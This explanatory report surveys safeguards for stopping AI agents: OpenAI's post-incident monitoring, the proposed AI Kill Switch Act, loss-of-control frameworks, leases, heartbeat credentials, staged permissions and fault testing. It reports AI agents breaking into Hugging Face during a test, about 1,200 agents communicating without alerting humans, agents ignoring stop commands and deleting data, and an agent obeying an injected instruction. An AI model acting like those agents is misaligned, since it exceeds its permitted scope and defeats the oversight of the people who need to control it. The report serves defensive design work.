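After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of its models' actions and written reasoning. According to its technical report, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

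Under this rule, staff who are unsure need proof of safety to let an experiment continue. If they needed proof of danger before stopping a costly experiment, they might keep investigating while it ran. If both targets are only just met, about an hour could pass between the detection and the pause. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so a pause an hour later would still have come before the break-in.

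A person still has to order the pause, so this is not yet a dead man's switch. OpenAI is also working on one that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages don't respond within a short period. Testing is a good place for a dead man's switch, because a false trigger would waste some computing time and delay the research but wouldn't cut off any customers.

Several members of Congress had asked OpenAI about the incident in August. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company wrote to two of them, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar's reply of that day gives its date as 31 August.

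In that reply, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs. Casar wrote that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the evaluations were allowed to continue each time. Casar also noted that none of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had alerted a human.

OpenAI's account of July supports part of this. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and then the tests resumed. The leaders of the response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. A switch that acts when staff fail to answer would not have activated, because staff did answer. The 30-minute rule might have helped more, but only if the alert had counted as severe and staff had recognised that they couldn't explain it.

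### A kill switch that waits for an order

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them.

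The secretary of homeland security could order a company to take such steps after any of these incidents:

- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
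- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

This is a kill switch, not a dead man's switch, because it does nothing until the secretary gives an order. The bill doesn't specify what a model should do if its company can't reach it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the scheme would still rely on private companies to cooperate.

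The bill addresses some of the harm that a stop could cause. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't decide within five days, the silence counts as a refusal and the order stands. The company can still go to court.

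The published draft of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, although news reports linked the bill to that incident. The bill might not have applied to the incident anyway, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. The model mainly responsible was also for internal use only. A government lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's systems is no longer part of a test, but the bill's text doesn't settle this.

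The bill was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web. The European Commission has had a similar power since 2 August 2026. It can require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, but that power also depends on someone deciding to use it.

### Emergency plans for losing control

An order or an automatic stop needs a threshold, but there is little agreement on where to set it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They also found that companies' safety frameworks took inconsistent approaches to raising the alarm. They recommend that developers write well-defined escalation procedures, practise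 them regularly, and prepare ways to contain a system quickly.

Since then, OpenAI's rule has set a threshold for one company, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* proposes a very different one for the country. OpenAI expects a pause when its staff can't rule out a severe problem, while one of the bill's tests is met only after at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A threshold as low as OpenAI's suits an experiment that staff can restart the next day, but would be hard to justify for a model that millions of people use. Practice drills would be a good way to find out what happens when a key person doesn't answer the phone.

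*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that the right response also depends on why people have lost control. In an accident, such as several AI systems driving one another into a harmful loop, nobody is working against the response. Automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading after a sharp fall, suit this case because they act at once, separate the systems and allow a quick restart.

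An AI system that is deliberately resisting control needs a different approach, because it may adapt to whatever people do and wait for them to relax. In this case, Gruetzemacher recommends that people, rather than the machine, escalate through a series of increasingly severe steps. Those with the proper authority would approve each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was over.

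| Severity | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a single facility | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a human must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| Significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns and splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks and denying computing power |
| Widespread emergency | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm |

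The distinction is useful, but it is hardest to apply when a company loses contact with an AI system, because staff may not know whether the network failed or the system cut the connection. The framework Gruetzemacher proposes does not cover detection or verification, and nobody has tested it in an exercise or a real incident. Staff could sensibly start with a circuit-breaker, because they can reverse it if the cause turns out to be harmless. They would need to investigate before restarting, since an adversary might simply resume.

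Gruetzemacher also wants circuit-breakers to be fail-safe, so that a compromised one disconnects the AI instead of leaving it running. This is a good default for a single data centre.

A footnote takes the same idea much further, suggesting that procedures may be needed that default to the most severe response without further instructions if nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure. That response includes shutting down electricity, which Gruetzemacher expects to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. But the paper warns that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable at this level because of the harm a false alarm would do.

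Such a default would have the same weakness as a retaliation system that waits for silence, because a severe storm, a war or an ordinary cyberattack could also cut off the people in charge. The default would then take effect just when hospitals and water systems most needed power. Gruetzemacher would set extreme thresholds for automatic triggers at this level, so silence alone would presumably not be enough. But any other evidence would have to come from sources that the same disaster couldn't disable, and the footnote doesn't specify any.

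## Which safeguards work, and how have they been tested?

An automatic stop ends an agent's harmless work along with its dangerous work, which gives companies a reason not to install one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined what people lacked when AI agents went wrong, sorting 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, some of which overlap. In 81 incidents, people couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent. In 42, they tried to stop it or take over and failed, and in 42 they had no effective way to repair the harm.

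People needed controls between handing over a whole task and switching the agent off, but few products offered them. One user saw an agent deleting emails in bulk and repeatedly used a phone to tell it to stop, without effect. By the time the user reached a computer and ended the program, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

These incidents show a need for intermediate controls, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether any particular control would have helped. Their counts also can't show how common each failure is, because failures that companies catch internally rarely become public.

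Lost contact is not one of the 12 categories, and safeguards triggered by it would have done little in some of the worst cases. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, so a rule that took effect after ten seconds of silence would have been too late to stop it. Agents also need limits on what they can do while the link is working.

### Authority that runs out

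A lease, like the 30-second route permission in the Swedish railway draft, expires even if no message withdrawing it arrives. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server must get that computer's approval before letting anyone change the file. If the computer stops responding, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change. A broken link therefore delays the change but doesn't leave anyone relying on an outdated file.

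A shorter lease means a shorter delay, but the holder has to renew it more often. Based on measurements from a real system, a 10-second lease was estimated to cut checking traffic to 10% of what it would be if computers asked before every use. Longer leases would save little more.

The lease has to expire safely even if the two sides' clocks disagree. Suppose a controller grants an agent a 60-second lease on a database, and each clock may run up to 1% fast or slow. The agent counts from the moment it sends its request. In the worst case:

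- The agent's clock runs 1% slow, so it takes 60 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 60.6 real seconds to count to 60.
- The controller's clock runs 1% fast, so it counts 60.6 × 1.01 ≈ 61.2 seconds in that time.

The controller must therefore wait about 61.2 seconds by its own clock after its last grant before giving the authority to another agent. Clock errors in the other direction only add traffic, because the agent gives up its lease early and has to renew more often.

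The request always comes before the grant, so this wait is long enough no matter how long the reply takes. If the agent counted from the reply's arrival instead, a reply that took 20 seconds could let it keep acting for about 20 seconds after another agent had taken over. *Physical AI* (2026), a work on AI in robots, does not allow a delayed reply to start a new lease merely by arriving.

A robot may also need time to make itself safe. According to *Physical AI*, the robot must begin its preset fallback no later than when the lease expires, and the lease must leave time for that fallback. If another machine may enter the area at 60 seconds, a robot arm that needs four seconds to withdraw must start by 56 seconds.

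An agent could also send a command just before its lease expires, and the command could arrive after another agent has taken over. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google handled this problem in Chubby, a service that helps Google's programs agree on which of them is in charge. Chubby numbers each grant of authority, and the server that receives a command can reject it if the number is out of date. For servers that can't check the number, Chubby can wait up to a minute after losing contact with a program before giving its authority to another.

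In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) likewise argues that the system an AI agent is trying to change must check whether the agent still has authority to change it. An agent that has lost its authority may be working correctly but have no information about the loss.

Chubby also provides the best field evidence for leases. In 1989, Gray and Cheriton acknowledged that people had little experience of using leases in real systems. By 2006, Google had run many copies of Chubby for over a year, with a standard lease of 12 seconds, and several copies each served tens of thousands of programs at once. This shows that leases work at scale for software that follows the rules, but it is weaker evidence that they would work for an agent that tries to get round the rules.

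### Leases for AI agents

An AI agent may start other agents, and these can keep running after someone stops the first one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends passing the stop command down to them, but that message can get lost. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) tested a design that works like a lease and needs no such message. A service accepts an agent's request only if it comes with a recent signed heartbeat from the parent, the agent that delegated the work. The service checks the heartbeat's age against its own clock, so it doesn't have to contact anyone.

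Deochake ran five agents on a language model and then killed their parent. With ordinary credentials, which last an hour, the agents made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued. With the heartbeat credentials, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. In a larger test with 49 agents in four levels, killing the top agent cut off all the others within about 16 seconds.

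In another test, an agent received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. It obeyed and kept trying, but all ten attempts failed. This is why the check has to happen outside the agent. The agent's own software may not be enough either. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used agent frameworks didn't reliably stop actions.

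The experiment was small and used one model, but its main result should carry over to stronger models because it depends on the services refusing requests. However, a heartbeat, like an automatically renewed chip licence, doesn't show that anyone has checked the parent's behaviour. A thief who copied the parent's signing key could also keep producing valid heartbeats.

### Withdrawing permissions in stages

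Staged de-escalation removes the most dangerous permissions first, so that a short outage doesn't stop harmless work. The table shows how it might work for a hypothetical agent that manages a company's customer records.

| Length of silence | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | Everything it normally does | Sends a notice to customers |
| 10 seconds to 1 minute | Anything except start an irreversible action | Sorts records, but sends no new notices |
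| 1 to 10 minutes | Finish reversible work already under way | Completes an update that it can undo |
| Over 10 minutes | Enter a safe stop | Saves its progress and waits |

An irreversible action that starts just before the ten-second mark could still be running after a minute, when the agent is allowed to finish only reversible work. The agent should therefore start an irreversible action only if it can complete it within 50 seconds, or divide a longer one into steps with safe places to stop.

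Suppose the link fails 100 times a month. Of these outages, 80 last less than 10 seconds, 15 up to a minute, four up to 10 minutes, and one longer. An agent that stopped completely after 10 seconds would stop 20 times. The staged agent would stop completely only once, and it would be just as strict about starting irreversible actions.

The main difficulty is knowing which actions are reversible. In one incident from Wang and colleagues' collection, a Google coding agent was clearing temporary files for a single project when it deleted everything on that part of the user's disk, with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that no later action can undo the disclosure of information to outsiders. An agent should treat an action as irreversible unless its designers have tested a way to undo it.

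Chubby has used a simple form of staging in the field. When a program's lease runs out, the program stops using stored data that may be out of date, and Chubby warns it that its session is in "jeopardy". The program then has 45 seconds to restore contact before the session ends. It can pause instead of restarting, which helps large services that are slow to start. But these stages don't sort a program's actions by how much harm they could do.

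For AI agents, staging is mostly a proposal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests giving agents standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks and, in areas such as healthcare, permissions that change with the risk. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes reducing an agent's authority when its behaviour no longer justifies that authority, for example by lowering a spending limit or requiring more approvals. The paper includes no experiment on that part of the design.

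### Making permissions slow to return

Staging alone doesn't determine what happens when the link repeatedly drops and returns. Hysteresis, which Oktenli proposed for weapons, makes permissions harder to regain than to lose. Suppose an agent regains its ordinary permissions only after five minutes of steady contact, and needs new approval from a person before it can resume irreversible actions. Suppose also that the link fails for 90 seconds, works for 30, and repeats this pattern until it recovers for good after the fifth outage.

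| Time | Link | Agent without hysteresis | Agent with hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Fails | Has every permission | Has every permission |
| 0:10 | Silent | Starts no irreversible action | Starts no irreversible action |
| 1:00 | Silent | Finishes reversible work | Finishes reversible work |
| 1:30 | Returns | Regains every permission | Continues to finish reversible work |
| 2:00 | Fails again | Keeps every permission for 10 seconds | No change |
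| 9:30 | Returns for good | Regains every permission for the fifth time | Starts counting five minutes |
| 14:30 | Steady | Has every permission | Starts new reversible work and asks a person about the rest |

In the first nine and a half minutes, the agent without hysteresis could start irreversible actions for a total of 170 seconds, including 50 seconds when the link was down. The agent with hysteresis could start them for a total of ten seconds, all at the beginning.

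Making an agent wait before it regains its permissions means losing work after harmless interruptions. If the agent needed five minutes of steady contact but the link failed for 15 seconds every four minutes, it would never regain them. Designers therefore have to consider how often the link normally fails when they choose the waiting period.

European railways use this kind of rule every day. A train that stops after losing radio contact needs the signaller's permission to go beyond its shortened movement authority. There is less evidence for AI agents. In *HearthNet* (2026), a design for agents that run a smart home, an agent that reconnects with an expired lease must update its information and request new authorisation. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which a supervisor can withdraw an agent's autonomy unilaterally, but restoring it takes a joint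 decision. In the model, the withdrawal works only if the supervisor's own decision rule accepts it.

The agent also has to find out what happened to its unfinished actions before it acts again. If it ordered a spare part just before the link failed, the order may have gone through, and repeating it could buy a second part. Engineers usually number each request so that the receiver can ignore repeats. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* warns that an AI agent may split the order or use a different tool when it tries again, so the numbers no longer match. The agent should therefore check the first order before it plans another.

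### Keeping a fleet from acting together

Random delays prevent machines from responding or reconnecting at the same moment. If each of the 12,000 machines in the earlier reconnection example waited a random time of up to a minute before calling, about 200 would call each second, below the controller's limit of 500. If random delays also spread the 250 MW cut in exports from the 100,000 solar inverters over ten minutes, exports would fall by about 25 MW a minute, which would give power stations time to replace the lost power.

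A cap limits how many machines may act at once. Machines that have lost contact can't find out how many others are acting, so the operator has to assign their time slots beforehand. For example, each inverter could have one of 20 one-minute slots, counted from the moment it loses contact, so that only about 5,000 inverters would act in any minute of a shared outage. A controller can also cap how many machines it lets reconnect at once. Jarmak recommends this alongside random delays, with some capacity set aside for recovery.

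Some machines that lose contact can at first keep running on their last known good settings. Google used Chubby to copy configuration files to computing clusters around the world, and a cluster that lost contact kept its existing copy until the link returned. This avoids a needless shutdown, but the cluster will miss any urgent change made in the meantime. Settings that could become dangerous when out of date should therefore have an expiry date.

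A backup link can prevent loss of contact. In Deochake's simulation, services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when the network lost 10% of heartbeats. Sending each heartbeat by two paths cut this to 0.01%. The simulation assumed that losses were independent, so it doesn't cover a power cut that disables both paths. Services also refused some requests at 1% loss, even though they tolerated three missed heartbeats in a row and no agent missed even two. Those refusals probably affected agents that had not yet received their first heartbeat, and issuing one when an agent starts could prevent them.

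Causes that could make both a system and its backup fail can be hard to spot. Google stored Chubby's backups in a different building, partly because a file server in the same building might have relied on Chubby itself. Distance alone isn't enough, as the German railway's two cut cables showed.

### Where the safeguards conflict

A delay that protects the grid also keeps some inverters sending power to local wires that may be overloaded. Adding a random delay of up to ten minutes to an AI agent's 60-second lease would let the agent act unsupervised for up to 11 minutes.

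Designers can avoid much of this conflict by setting a separate delay for each action instead of one for the whole machine. An agent can stop taking irreversible actions immediately and wait a random time only before it reconnects or hands off its work. An inverter that measures a dangerous voltage on its own wires can cut its power exports immediately while the others take turns.

Tolerating more missed heartbeats has a similar drawback. In Deochake's simulation, when 10% of heartbeats were lost, services that accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, compared with 1.11% under a 10-second limit. But the longer limit let an agent continue for up to 40 seconds after someone stopped its parent, instead of 20.

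Hysteresis, in this case a delay before returning to normal operation, can make a cascade of failures worse. If a server recovers from a brief fault but stays out of service for five minutes, the other servers have to carry its load in the meantime. A delay is therefore better suited to restoring dangerous permissions than to resuming routine work.

### Causing failures on purpose

Chubby had a weakness similar to that of the Fire Scout's lost-link software. Burrows wrote that the code that moved Chubby from a failed server to a new one had been "a rich source of interesting bugs" because it ran much less often than the rest of the code.

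Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system responds. In one test, Deochake gave an agent one heartbeat and then cut it off. The service began refusing the agent's requests after eight seconds, exactly as predicted. In another, a service whose clock was 30 seconds slow kept accepting requests for 70 seconds instead of 40.

Jarmak recommends testing a coding agent by killing it at five points, from before it starts a job to after it has safely recorded the result. The most difficult case is when the agent is killed after it takes an outside action, such as making a payment, but before it records it. When it restarts, it can't tell from its records whether it has paid, so the test should check that it doesn't pay twice.

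Some cloud companies also deliberately cause outages in their live services. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to fix whatever breaks. Google found that its teams relied on the worldwide version of Chubby as if it could never fail. So it began taking the service down on purpose in any quarter when real faults had not caused enough downtime, which exposed the programs that couldn't cope without it.

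A drill tests only the failures that someone thought to include. Before its 2021 outage, Facebook had never run a drill that simulated losing the network that joined all its data centres. Some drills are also too dangerous to run on live equipment, such as cutting contact with an armed drone over a town, so operators have to rely on simulators and test ranges.

### Looking for hazards before they happen

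Hazard analysis is a way to find failures that nobody has thought to test. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts an established method for AI systems. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and how information returns to the controllers. The analyst then looks for control actions that could be unsafe and works out what could cause them.

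The method covers four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table gives examples of them for an agent that should stop safely when it loses contact.

| Problem with the control action | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | The agent keeps working because a faulty program still sends heartbeats after the controller has crashed |
| It happens when nobody needs it | A delayed heartbeat stops an agent that is working properly |
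| It happens at the wrong time | The agent stops after deleting old records but before checking the new ones |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The agent resumes work when the link returns for a few seconds |

Barrett and colleagues used the method to list ways in which people could lose control of a system that contains AI. Some involve the technology, such as an AI that treats its controller as an impostor and rejects a genuine order. Others involve the people in charge, who may hesitate to switch off a system they depend on, or may relax the safeguards after a long period without accidents.

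The researchers tried the method on one imagined case, an intelligence agency's AI agent that looks for bomb threats in online chats, and found it straightforward to apply. This trial doesn't show that the method prevents accidents. The researchers didn't compare it with other methods, and they acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. They also left out interactions between AI agents, so an engineer would need further analysis to find a possible cascade among them.

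### Which safeguards have the strongest evidence

Years of field use expose a safeguard to real faults but rarely show what would have happened without it. Controlled tests can show this, though usually on a small scale. The table ranks safeguards from strongest to weakest evidence, with the most weight given to those that have both long field use and controlled tests.

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Field use | Evidence for AI agents |
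|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | A machine keeps authority after losing contact | Work stops if renewals fail | Google's Chubby | Controlled test with a small group |
| Independent backup links | One fault cuts off a machine | Extra equipment, possibly with a hidden shared cause | Aircraft, railways and computer networks | Simulation |
| Random delays and caps | Many machines act or reconnect together | Slower response | Cloud services | Engineering advice |
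| Last known good settings | A short outage causes a needless stop | Old instructions may become unsafe | Chubby's configuration files | Little direct evidence |
| Staged de-escalation | Every outage stops everything, or nothing | Someone must judge which actions are reversible | A simple version in Chubby | Proposals |
| Hysteresis | A flickering link restores dangerous permissions | Work stays paused after contact returns | European trains | Proposals and a mathematical model |

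The safeguards are listed by how well they have been tested, not by how much they could help. Staged de-escalation comes closest to the intermediate controls missing from the 695 incidents, but it has some of the weakest evidence that it works for AI agents. Developers can combine it with a lease, so that an agent's authority still expires if the staged rules fail.
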